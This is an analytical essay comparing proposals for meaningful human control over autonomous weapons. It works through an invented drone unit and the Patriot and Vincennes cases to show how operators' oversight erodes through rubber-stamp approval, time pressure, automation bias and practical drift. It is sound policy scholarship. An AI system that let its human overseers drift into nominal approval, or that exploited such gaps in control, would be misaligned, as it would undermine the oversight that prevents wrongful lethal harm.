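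A weapon fails Kwik's framework when the person deploying it can't understand it well enough to choose or restrict it. Kwik repeats an old story about a neural network that seemed to sort friendly from enemy tanks with high accuracy, until someone noticed that it was responding to whether the sky was overcast. Whether or not the story is true, a unit that knew only the accuracy figure would have wrongly believed it understood its weapon.

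Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it, and looked for common features. His framework is a good summary of the measures people in the debate ask for, but it isn't evidence that those measures prevent wrong engagements. It also begins when a commander considers an attack, so it leaves out most of design and testing.

### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what would make an attack somebody's own act. They borrow the idea of guidance control from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. According to Devitt's summary in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a person has guidance control over an action if she can reason it through beforehand, can change course for ethical reasons, and decides by her own reasoning.

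Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. When a person hands a decision to a machine, compatibilists can therefore ask whether the right connection between human reasons and the outcome remains. On a rival view, responsibility requires a special human power to escape causes, so handing over the decision might destroy responsibility at once.

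Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

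Suppose the invented unit's commander wants army trucks destroyed, but only away from civilians, and a bus pulls up beside the target. If the attack goes ahead, tracking has failed even though a human approved the truck, and it doesn't matter whether the software or the operator missed the bus. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), international law lecturer Masoud Zamani quotes a formulation that counts the operators and their interfaces as part of the system. That reading suits a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator who approves everything then makes tracking fail just as bad software does.

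Tracing fails if everyone involved can show that they lacked the knowledge or the opportunity to prevent the outcome, even if someone signed a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

Tracking is probably the most demanding idea in the five proposals and the hardest to test. A manufacturer, a commander and an operator may have different reasons, and nobody can check a drone's behavior against unwritten reasons. In practice, testing for tracking requires clear orders and recorded limits of use.

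### Where the proposals agree and where they part

| Proposal | What it demands | When people exercise control | A weapon fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Conscious decisions, enough information, design and training for control | At the decision to use it, with preparation beforehand | Its operator decides by reflex or can't judge lawfulness |
| Roff and Moyes | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely action, accountability | At every attack, and also before and after | It goes from one attack to another without a new human order |
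| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking of human reasons and facts, tracing to a person | Anywhere from design to operation | It carries on when the reasons for the attack have gone, or nobody can answer for it |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, supervision | Mainly in use | No mix of measures makes its effects reasonably certain |
| Kwik | Awareness, weaponeering, context control, and the predictability and accountability that follow | From planning the attack to assessing it | The person deploying it can't understand or restrict it |

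Four demands recur in the table in one form or another: people must know the weapon and the setting, they must have the time and power to act on what they know, the effects must be predictable enough to judge in advance, and someone must be responsible. States name similar requirements. According to Zamani, the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report lists sufficient information; the exercise of judgement; limits on targets, duration, area and scale; and the ability to change the mission or switch the weapon off.

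This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later proposals draw on the earlier ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite both earlier papers, and Kwik built his framework from existing literature, including all three. The overlap shows that people in the debate have settled on a shared vocabulary. The better argument for the four demands is that the invented unit goes wrong in an obvious way if any one of them is missing.

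The sharpest disagreement is over when a human must exercise control. Roff and Moyes place control at the level of the single attack, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement. On their view, a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow an outcome to be traced back to a human anywhere along the chain, including a designer. They describe the same split among earlier writers. Roorda thought that NATO's targeting procedures, properly followed, preserve control, while O'Connell and Asaro insisted that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

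Roff has since argued in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules and never about physical control, since nobody controls an arrow once it has left the bow. She imagines an autonomous combat aircraft that assesses a threat, chooses a munition, fires and flies home, and says it could meet the standard. This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 briefing's requirement of a human order before each attack, unless the whole sortie counts as one attack.

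She adds that people who insist on a human pressing a button may end up preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon that would do less harm. This is a good argument against treating the button press as sufficient, but it doesn't show that anyone can do without a judgement about the particular attack.

In the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, Trabucco argues that Article 36's demand for information adds nothing because the law already requires attackers to gather it, and that accountability can't affect how a weapon behaves because it comes after the attack. The first point is fair as a matter of law, but a standard can still specify which information an operator needs. On accountability, Roff and Moyes answer that people who expect to face consequences take more care beforehand, which is plausible, though neither side offers data. Trabucco instead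 looks for control at every stage of the weapon's life, but she declines to say that the stages add up to meaningful control, which she calls "a moving target", so no weapon could fail her standard.

For a semi-autonomous weapon, the dispute is narrower than it appears, because the operator must select each target anyway. A minimum standard can therefore require the operator to make a judgement at each attack and also regulate the earlier decisions about screens, training and workload that determine how good that judgement can be.

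The live link is harder to require. Kwik found that it was the only element that some sources actively opposed as a strict legal requirement. Zamani also notes that the remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot often malfunctioned in Syria. A minimum that required an unbroken link would fail every drone that an enemy managed to jam. For the invented unit, it seems enough to require that no attack begins without the link, and that everyone knows what the munition does if the link breaks after release.

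### Can one safeguard make up for another?

A minimum standard must also specify whether strength in one element can compensate for weakness in another. Roff and Moyes treat their elements as cumulative. Kwik allows some exchange, and cites Roorda's example of a commander who doesn't fully understand a weapon and so restricts its use more tightly. This is sensible up to a point. For example, using the invented drone in an area without civilians can make up for a slow abort function.

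Kwik quotes van den Boogaard and Roorda, who go further and say that a full capacity to decide on a weapon's use may fully compensate for an inability to understand its effects. That can't be right for a minimum standard, except when the commander decides not to use the weapon. To choose a place where the drone is safe, she has to know what makes it dangerous. The standard should set a minimum for each condition and allow trade-offs only above those minimums.

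### Conditions for the invented unit

Translated into statements about the invented drone unit, the shared demands look roughly like this.

| Condition | What a tester can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The commander and operators can say what the software recognises and where it tends to fail | Answers in a written or simulator test | Which failures they must know about |
| The unit has error rates for this type of target and terrain | Whether the figures exist, and what they are | How many errors are tolerable |
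| The drone stays within its limits of use | Area, duration, target types and number of attacks in trials | Whether the limits suit the mission |
| The operator has current information | Age of the picture and of other reports | How old is too old in this place |
| The operator has time to check and refuse | Seconds available per proposal, and whether silence counts as refusal | How much time a careful person needs |
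| The operator can state why this object is a lawful target | Whether a reason was on record before approval | Whether the reason is a good one |
| Someone has weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage | Whether and when the assessment took place | The assessment itself |
| The unit can call off an attack until a known moment | Delay and success rate of the abort command | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
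| Investigators can reconstruct each attack | Share of sampled attacks with complete records | Whether the records explain the decision |
| A named person answers for each decision | Whether there is a name | Whether that person had enough knowledge and power to deserve blame |

The middle column mostly covers whether something exists or how large it is, and the right-hand column covers whether it is enough. Roff and Moyes wrote that fixing this level of "sufficiency" may be difficult and that the choice is political and not purely technical. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a shorter test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. Only discernment is hard to express as a number.

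Measurement can still remove much of the vagueness. If each hypothetical drone sends 30 proposals an hour, an operator with one drone has at most two minutes for each proposal. With five drones, the operator has at most 24 seconds, including the time it takes to find the right window on the screen. Reviewers may disagree over whether 24 seconds is enough to look for a clinic near the truck, but they would be disagreeing about a definite figure, which they can test in a trial.

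The condition about stating a reason needs the most care because it comes closest to the operator's own judgement. Devitt starts from the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief. To know that a person is a civilian, a combatant must identify the person correctly, believe the identification and have good grounds for it, so being right by luck is not enough. In one of her examples, a combatant takes someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The belief is true, but the organisation also treats wounded fighters, so the treatment is not good grounds for it.

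In the invented unit, the software is right in 96% of its proposals, so an operator who approved everything without looking would also be right 96% of the time. Very few of those approvals would be based on knowledge rather than luck, but a reviewer who counted only correct attacks would still judge the operator to be good.

A stated reason helps to separate the two cases, as long as the operator gives it before approving and it refers to something other than the software's label. "It left the depot with the column we have followed since morning, and the road is empty" is a better reason than "The system classified it as a military truck." But operators can learn to recite stock phrases, so the condition also needs checks on their behaviour. Devitt discusses a possible basis for such a check, the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that someone who knows a thing would not have believed it if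 it had been false. In the invented unit, that means asking whether the operator would have rejected the target if it had been a farm lorry.

Devitt also considers a drone that normally confirms targets using its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, the drone's own camera and software may not justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw. The invented unit's minimum could likewise require it to stop approving targets when it loses a source of information that the approval relied on, until it regains the source or a reviewer accepts a substitute.

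### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Human control has become popular across the spectrum of opinion, and Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a watchword in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Critics suspect that it is popular because everyone can read their own position into it. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it might be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and that it could mislead policy if it entered international agreements undefined. Similarly, Kwik argues that nobody can disprove the claim that human control promotes compliance with IHL until someone says what the control consists of.

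Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Roff recalls that Moyes privately described "meaningful human control" as a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table. In a passage that Zamani quotes, the United States objects that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. It also holds that no fixed level of human judgement fits every context. A minimum standard can still be clear if it varies with the type of weapon, though whether it should vary is a separate question.

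Zamani's more precise complaint is that Article 36, in its 2013 paper, asks the British government for two different commitments. It first asks for a commitment to meaningful human control over individual attacks and, a page later, for a commitment not to develop weapons that could undertake attacks without such control. The first is a rule about conduct, which a unit may keep in one attack and break in the next, while the second bans a class of weapons regardless of how people use them.

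The two requests are compatible if nobody could ever use a certain weapon with meaningful control, because a rule for single attacks then already forbids every use of it and a ban adds little. But read literally, the second request would ban every weapon that could attack without control. That includes the invented drone, because someone could switch off its approval step, and many weapons that people normally control well. A minimum standard for weapons in service should therefore be a rule about attacks, backed by design requirements that make the rule possible to follow. A state that also wants to ban a class of weapons should say so separately and define the class by something other than lack of control.

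Roff and Moyes answer the general charge of vagueness by saying that "meaningful" only marks what policymakers still have to define, which concedes most of the point. A stronger reply is that other areas of law also use imprecise terms. Few laws specify exactly how much care is reasonable for a driver in fog. Courts decide case by case, and after enough cases drivers and insurers have a fair idea of what counts as reasonable. IHL relies on such terms too. It forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "constant care", and soldiers have to apply both. Boulanin and colleagues' "reasonable certainty" is a similar standard.

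The reply works only under conditions that military practice often doesn't meet. Courts give "reasonable" meaning by hearing both sides and publishing their reasons, but armies seldom publish their reasons for an attack. A military can also weaken the standard by approving careless attacks for years and calling them reasonable. Roff and Moyes saw this risk in the law as a whole, and called its flexibility both a benefit and a potential harm.

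Zamani concludes that meaningful human control works better as a framework for legal reviews, monitoring and safeguards before deployment than as a standard for the battlefield, where it may not work in practice. For the invented unit, such a framework would cover the screen, the training and the limits of use, but very little of the few seconds in which an operator accepts or rejects a truck, which are the reason for having an operator. Merel Ekelhof warns in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context, which favours a standard for the battlefield. An army could begin with the single rule that no approval counts unless the operator has first recorded a reason. After a few hundred approvals and refusals, its lawyers would have real cases to help them work out how much control is "enough" when a weapon is used over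 a village.

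## Should the same minimum apply to every weapon?

Army lawyers may learn from their cases how much control is enough for weapons used over a village, but that standard is of little use to a ship's captain defending against a missile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1,500 metres in five seconds, so a ship's gun with that range has five seconds to destroy it, and nobody on board can deliberate in that time. A drone hunting military vehicles in a town can usually circle for another minute, which may give someone time to notice that its target is a civilian lorry.

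### One rule for both weapons

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets the same requirements for every weapon, with no exception for defensive ones. Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. He asks that whoever starts an attack should be fully aware of the situation in the target area, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a quick way to call it off.

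A single rule is easy to teach and to check. An investigator has to find out what the operator knew and did, but not whether the street counted as urban or the mission as defensive. Nobody can loosen the requirement by relabelling a mission. Drift is also easier to see, because the requirement stays the same when the front line moves.

The ship's gun can't meet Sharkey's demand for time to deliberate. If the navy switched it off, the crew would lose their protection and hardly any civilian would be safer. States would probably refuse a rule requiring deliberation, or accept it and then interpret "deliberation" so loosely that an order the captain gave that morning would count. A drone unit could use the same loose interpretation.

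A uniform rule can also be lenient. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a Dutch approach under which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Both the gun and the drone would pass, even if the drone found a vehicle hours after the attack was planned. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard this as deeply problematic wherever civilians are present.

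The case for varying the minimum is that target, setting and speed change what a person can usefully do. A mistaken shot at a missile wastes ammunition, while a vehicle usually has people in it. Far out at sea, there are few bystanders to protect. Speed is a more doubtful reason to reduce control, because it is partly a design choice. It should count only when the enemy imposes it, as when a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, and not when an army chooses to build a faster drone.

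### Three jobs and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who belong to Sharkey's committee, propose that human control should serve the same purposes for every weapon, but that the means should vary. They give the human three jobs.

The person must act as a fail-safe, preventing an unlawful attack when the weapon malfunctions or misreads the scene. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person would be unlikely to make those mistakes and can therefore catch them.

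The person must also be accountable. A war crime conviction generally requires intent or knowledge, so if software chose the target, a court could have nobody to convict.

Finally, the person must be the moral agent, so that a human being rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Control is sufficient only if it ensures that the person does all three jobs.

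The levels come from Sharkey, with small changes. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept some that he rejects.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | Only as an agreed exception |
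| 4 | Can veto an attack that otherwise goes ahead | Unacceptable | Only as an agreed exception |
| 5 | Takes no part after activation | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Level 1 or 2 is the default for every weapon. Allowing less human control requires an exception that states have agreed internationally and written as an if-then rule. The "if" part describes the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the required level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects, and its surroundings are simple and well understood, then a human must supervise its choices and be able to override them. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they favour the stricter levels. A state that wants an exception would have to notify the others, draft the rule and give its reasons.

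The strict default also keeps the list short. Suppose states described each use of a weapon by five yes-or-no features: whether it is defensive, whether the target is known in advance, whether people are inside the target, whether civilians are near, and whether the weapon loiters. These features give 32 possible combinations. States would need to agree only on the few that permit less control, and any combination they forgot would stay under the strict rule.

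### The gun, the town drone and the invented unit

The ship's gun is a natural candidate for level 4, and Amoroso and Tamburrini name Phalanx, an American gun of this kind, as an example. A veto is of little use, though, when there are only five seconds to give it. The captain does most of the fail-safe's job beforehand, by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and in which directions it may not fire. She can also answer for those decisions. Nobody's life depends on the gun's choice of target as long as the object really is a missile. But Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people, which Sharkey cites as an argument against level 4. So the exception should depend on what the sensors might mistake for a missile, and shouldn't apply when the ship is near a busy airport.

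The town drone has nearly every feature that calls for strict control. It attacks, loiters, and picks targets as they appear. The vehicles it targets have crews, and civilians are all around. Under the framework, a human must choose each target at level 1 or 2.

The invented drone unit fails the default because its procedure is level 3, even though a person approves every attack. In open country, an exception could cover it if a human confirmed that no civilians or civilian objects were present, but states haven't agreed on any such exception. Over villages, the unit would have to change its procedure. The operator could choose among several vehicles marked on the screen (level 2), or study the scene before the software labelled anything (level 1).

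The difference between levels 2 and 3 is small, though. A list with one truck on it is a level 3 proposal, and Sharkey warns that even with a longer list, operators may just accept the top entry. Like the loop phrases, the levels don't show whether anyone is thinking, so a minimum based on them would still need separate conditions on time, information and recorded reasons.

### How context can excuse drift

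The GGE's draft of December 2025 uses the phrase "context-appropriate", which offers similar flexibility without levels or a list. Delegations were still debating its meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Its advantages are that nobody has to foresee every future weapon and that commanders have to think about the place where they are operating.

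But a context-appropriate standard provides no fixed point from which to measure drift. Suppose the invented unit won approval with one drone per operator and two minutes for each proposal. An offensive begins, some operators fall ill and the others take five drones each, which leaves them 24 seconds for each proposal. The commander explains that the enemy is moving fast and the villages are probably empty, and both may be true. Two months later the villagers are back, but nobody has reduced the workload. This is drift from the baseline, but under a context-appropriate standard the commander can call each step an adaptation, because the standard has changed along with the practice.

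A partial remedy is to make the requirement easier to raise than to lower when the context changes. A commander who sees children near the road could immediately order a second look at every truck. She would need permission from someone outside the unit to drop a check, and that permission would expire on a set date. The unit would sometimes lose a lawful target as a result. An army that finds this unacceptable can ask for permission in advance for the situations it foresees, which amounts to a list of exceptions.

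### Whether a list of exceptions removes the danger

A list stops the commander from openly lowering her unit's requirement by saying that 24 seconds seemed appropriate. But she can still misdescribe the situation by saying that the area is empty, that the mission is defensive or that the target is only an object, and these descriptions can drift just as the level of control can.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's wording shows how hard it is to draft an exception. In 2019, they wrote that level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles". That could cover a drone that escorts a convoy through a town and attacks any car that comes too close. Two years later, they limited the exception to weapons used exclusively to defend against objects. This closes most of the gap, as long as a car with a driver doesn't count as merely an object.

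Self-protection is another flexible label. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye said it understands that the GGE's text doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including those for self-protection, within limits a human authorised beforehand. If a drone attacks a van it has identified as the source of jamming, the drone's owner can call the attack self-protection regardless of where the van is.

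To fix this, the "if" part of an exception should be a condition that the unit can measure and must keep rechecking. An exception for unpopulated areas might require the unit to have watched the area for the past 24 hours and seen no civilians within two kilometres of the target. If the unit stops watching, the default applies again automatically. A software update that changes how the weapon selects targets should also suspend the exception until someone outside the unit has checked that the weapon still qualifies for it.

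Someone must also write the list, and international agreement is a long way off. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but didn't agree to negotiate a treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exceptions will make a strict default acceptable to military powers. But under the consensus rule, any state could block an exception that another state's navy depends on, so a navy would want its exceptions settled before it accepted the default.

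States can write national lists in the meantime. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive already resembled one. It allowed supervised autonomy for defending crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle, but not for selecting humans as targets. Senior officials could approve departures from these limits. Such a list means that someone has to sign off on each reduction in human control, though it doesn't guarantee that control stays high.

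The same minimum conditions should therefore apply to every weapon, but the procedure for meeting them can differ. With the ship's gun, the captain makes the judgement when turning on automatic fire, whereas with a drone over a town, someone has to make it at each attack.

### When the person is the weaker part

The argument so far depends on the assumption that more human involvement is safer. To support his case against level 3, Sharkey cites Mary Cummings's experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only approved or rejected them became significantly less accurate. Sharkey concludes that people need a larger role.

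Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argues that people judge badly under time pressure, so asking them to control a weapon at the moment of attack creates only an illusion of control. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Senior decision-makers would certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and the military would have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies targets and responds to surprises better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also end US manufacturers' protection against claims for battlefield accidents. She thinks there would be an obligation to use a weapon that proved better than people.

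She readily accepts automation in defensive guns, since even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. She also thinks the Tomahawk already does better than a pilot against buildings and bridges whose positions are well mapped. But she found machine vision deeply unreliable for moving or unexpected targets, and wanted humans to keep identifying them. In 2019, her argument would have left a human in control of the town drone. Image recognition has improved since then, but only tests of that weapon in that terrain could show whether it is now reliable enough.

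Cummings's two historical cases support her argument less than they first appear to. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq that they had mistaken for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One official investigation counted 130 human errors. The pilots failed, but a machine in their place would also have lacked the information that never reached them. In 1999, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the planners had the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The weapon worked, so the failure was in the advance approval that she wants to rely on.

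Cummings's argument also applies more to some levels than to others. An operator who can only approve or reject proposals, as in the invented unit, can't add a wrong target. If the software and its proposals stay the same, removing that operator can't reduce the number of wrong proposals that become attacks. Her objection is strongest at level 1, which Sharkey considers ideal, because people there search for targets themselves and can make their own mistakes, as the F-15 pilots did.

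An operator who only approves or rejects can still do harm by being slow. Suppose an update cuts the invented unit's wrong proposals from 40 to 5 per 1,000. An operator who still catches 80% of the wrong ones prevents 4 wrong engagements. If he also rejects 5% of the right ones, about 945 attacks on correct targets go ahead. If a bus pulls up unnoticed beside the truck while he is deciding in more than 4 of those attacks, or about 0.4%, his delay causes more wrong engagements than he prevents. Less human involvement would then be an improvement, at least by that count.

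### Accountability, dignity and the missing evidence

Amoroso and Tamburrini have a reply that applies even if the machine makes fewer errors on average. Machines and people err in different ways, so the machine may still make a disastrous mistake that a person would have caught. Every drone in a fleet may also share the same flaw, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly. A certificate based on average performance would not account for this risk.

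Cummings says responsibility is clear when a senior official has certified the target, although she doesn't name anyone who was held responsible for the embassy bombing. Making manufacturers liable would give them a reason to be careful and might compensate victims. But liability wouldn't replace the criminal punishment of individuals, which Amoroso and Tamburrini regard as a separate function of the law. Keeping an operator doesn't ensure accountability either, because someone who had 24 seconds and a misleading screen isn't a suitable person to punish.

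Some writers accept more autonomy than Amoroso and Tamburrini do. Nathan Wood, at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that weapons that attack without any human input or oversight at the time can be permissible. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) looks for control in military planning and design. Neither position removes the need to show that the earlier decisions still fit the situation when the weapon fires.

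A comparative trial could settle much of the dispute about safety. It would run the same scenarios with people alone, with software and an operator together, and with software alone. The scenarios should include decoys, unfamiliar terrain and civilians who arrive late. The operators should have months of routine work behind them, since fresh volunteers would probably be too alert. The testers would count wrong engagements and missed lawful targets, and check whether the errors cluster. To tell 5 wrong engagements per 1,000 proposals from 8, they would need roughly 11,000 proposals for each arrangement, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If software alone did clearly better over villages, even when an enemy was trying to fool it, the fail-safe argument for an operator would be much weaker there.

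Evidence on accountability would have to come from investigations. Researchers could compare attacks that an operator approved with cruise missile strikes on targets certified in advance, and check how often investigators established who was at fault and whether that person faced consequences. If neither outcome was more common when there had been an operator, the accountability argument would be much weaker.

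Testing weapons can't settle the argument about dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that killing a person is profoundly disrespectful if nobody decided that this person should die, however accurate the weapon. The philosopher Susanne Burri finds a machine that attacks a combatant no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts its prey. The comparison isn't very convincing, because people build the machine and choose where to send it. But Sparrow's argument applies only to attacks on people, so it could justify keeping an operator for the town drone while allowing the ship's gun to fire at missiles without one.

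## How does human control weaken after a weapon enters service?

An army can lose human control of a drone even while an operator still has an approval button on the screen. This happens when the operator gets less time, practice or information, and each change usually looks sensible to whoever makes it.

### Shortcuts that seem to work

Scott Snook, an organisational scholar and former US Army officer, described "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of the 1994 F-15 attack on American helicopters that Cummings also cites. Planners write rules for the worst day, and on ordinary days the rules seem clumsy, so each group adapts them to its own job. On Snook's account, a shortcut becomes dangerous when other people still rely on the rule it replaced. The helicopter crews routinely entered the zone before the fighters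 had swept it, and stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. This caused no trouble until the day the fighter pilots, going by the written order of entry, expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers on the US space shuttle noticed that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design didn't allow for. The shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. That decision then became a precedent for accepting worse damage on later flights. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan stressed that the managers had mostly followed their procedures. Because reviewers approved each step, this wasn't drift as defined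 here, and only a fixed minimum standard could have stopped it.

In both cases people learned from success, which is misleading when mistakes are rare. Suppose the invented drone unit requires its operators to compare each target with a map of clinics and schools. One busy night an operator skips the map, nothing goes wrong, and within a month nobody uses it. As in the earlier example of careless operators, wrong engagements double from 8 to 16 per 1,000 proposals. But nobody inspects most of the wrecks, so the unit learns of only one wrong engagement in four. It would get through 100 proposals without a known mistake 82% of the time with the map, and 67% of the time without it. Most crews that drop the check will therefore conclude that it was a waste of effort.

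### Speed and the air defence operator

Pressure for speed has shaped air defence for longer than it has shaped drones. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles such as Phalanx, eleven are wider-area systems such as Patriot, and six are built against ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded the range, target types, automated functions and upgrades. They couldn't watch operators at work, so they used how quickly a system can respond in automatic mode and how many targets it can track or attack at once as proxies for human control.

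They relied on public material, including manufacturers' marketing, ministry factsheets, press reports and existing databases. They warn that sellers may exaggerate and that ministries seldom publish failed tests. The rules of engagement, the orders that set when a crew may fire, are also mostly secret, so public sources may not show that a system's automatic mode is rarely used.

Many of the short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's S-400, which covers a much larger area, needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Successive upgrades moved more of the detecting, tracking and prioritising to software. Operators who once controlled the weapon now mostly monitor it. They have too little to do for long periods before having to do far too much in a few seconds. Because they rarely make the ordinary decisions,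 they also get little practice for the rare difficult one. Bode and Watts call the remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex" and conclude that in some situations human control has become meaningless, although a person formally keeps the final decision.

The catalogue is good evidence that software took over tasks, but weaker evidence that human control declined. Six seconds is how quickly a machine can work in automatic mode, and a crew in manual mode may take much longer. Defenders also needed some of that speed to counter fast, low-flying missiles. Some upgrades help the operator. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says the system's infrared camera lets a crew see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Since armies presumably approved each upgrade, the long trend looks more like the case of the shuttle's seals than like practical drift. But they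 may not have reviewed the upgrades' combined effect.

### What the Patriot crew had left to decide

The US Army used Patriot in automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Official statistics credited it with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the true figure below 9%. According to Bode and Watts, the Army nonetheless became so confident in Patriot over the next twelve years that it reduced its crews' training and experience.

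In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado. The British inquiry, which Bode and Watts quote, found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have threatened the battery. The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, received no reply and fired. They had about one minute to decide. An American F-16 pilot later attacked a Patriot battery after noticing that its radar had locked on to him. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen and accounted for two of the system's eleven engagements in the campaign.

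The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was supposed to check the software's classification before launching, but could check it only against other information from the same equipment. The crew's only confirmation was that the aircraft had not replied to an identification signal, which could also mean that the identification equipment had failed, as it often had in exercises. The battery was operating apart from the wider network, so the crew had no better picture to compare with their screen. The officer who decided to launch was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. British investigators found that the US Army trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

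Poor design, rather than drift, accounts for part of this. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the ones Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a friendly jet. The cut in training was a deliberate choice. The operators' judgement did drift, as crews came to trust a system whose weaknesses nobody had explained to them. A later review at the US Army Research Laboratory described a "blind faith in technology", but Bode and Watts cite no measurement of how well crews caught errors in 1991 and in 2003, so the decline in judgement is an inference.

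The identification equipment fits Vaughan's pattern more closely, because after enough exercises a known defect had apparently become an accepted part of how Patriot worked. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory board, noted that the equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that the fault had never attracted enough support for a proper repair.

The Army later required crews to get permission from an air force authority before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, observed that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. Human control can therefore increase again after an accident, but this can make the weapon less effective. An American law of 1987 forbids such missile defences to use lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision". Nobody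 has defined the phrase, and in Hawley's view little more than a "warm body" at the console satisfies it. The rule may have drifted, but without an original definition nobody can show that it once required more.

### The airliner that changed its number

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on the radar.

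The Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts summarise it, established that the crew told the captain the aircraft was descending while the system's data showed it climbing. An officer whose job included checking such reports didn't check this one. Later analysts found a possible reason for the error. Aegis had first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. If someone looked up 4474, the system could have given the altitude of the landing jet, which would have been descending. This explanation remains a reconstruction.

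The crew could still ask for the aircraft's altitude and look at the screen, but this no longer gave them a reliable answer because the number they used to identify the airliner had been reassigned. The frigate Sides, which had no Aegis system, received the same radar data and didn't fire because its captain thought the aircraft hadn't behaved like a fighter.

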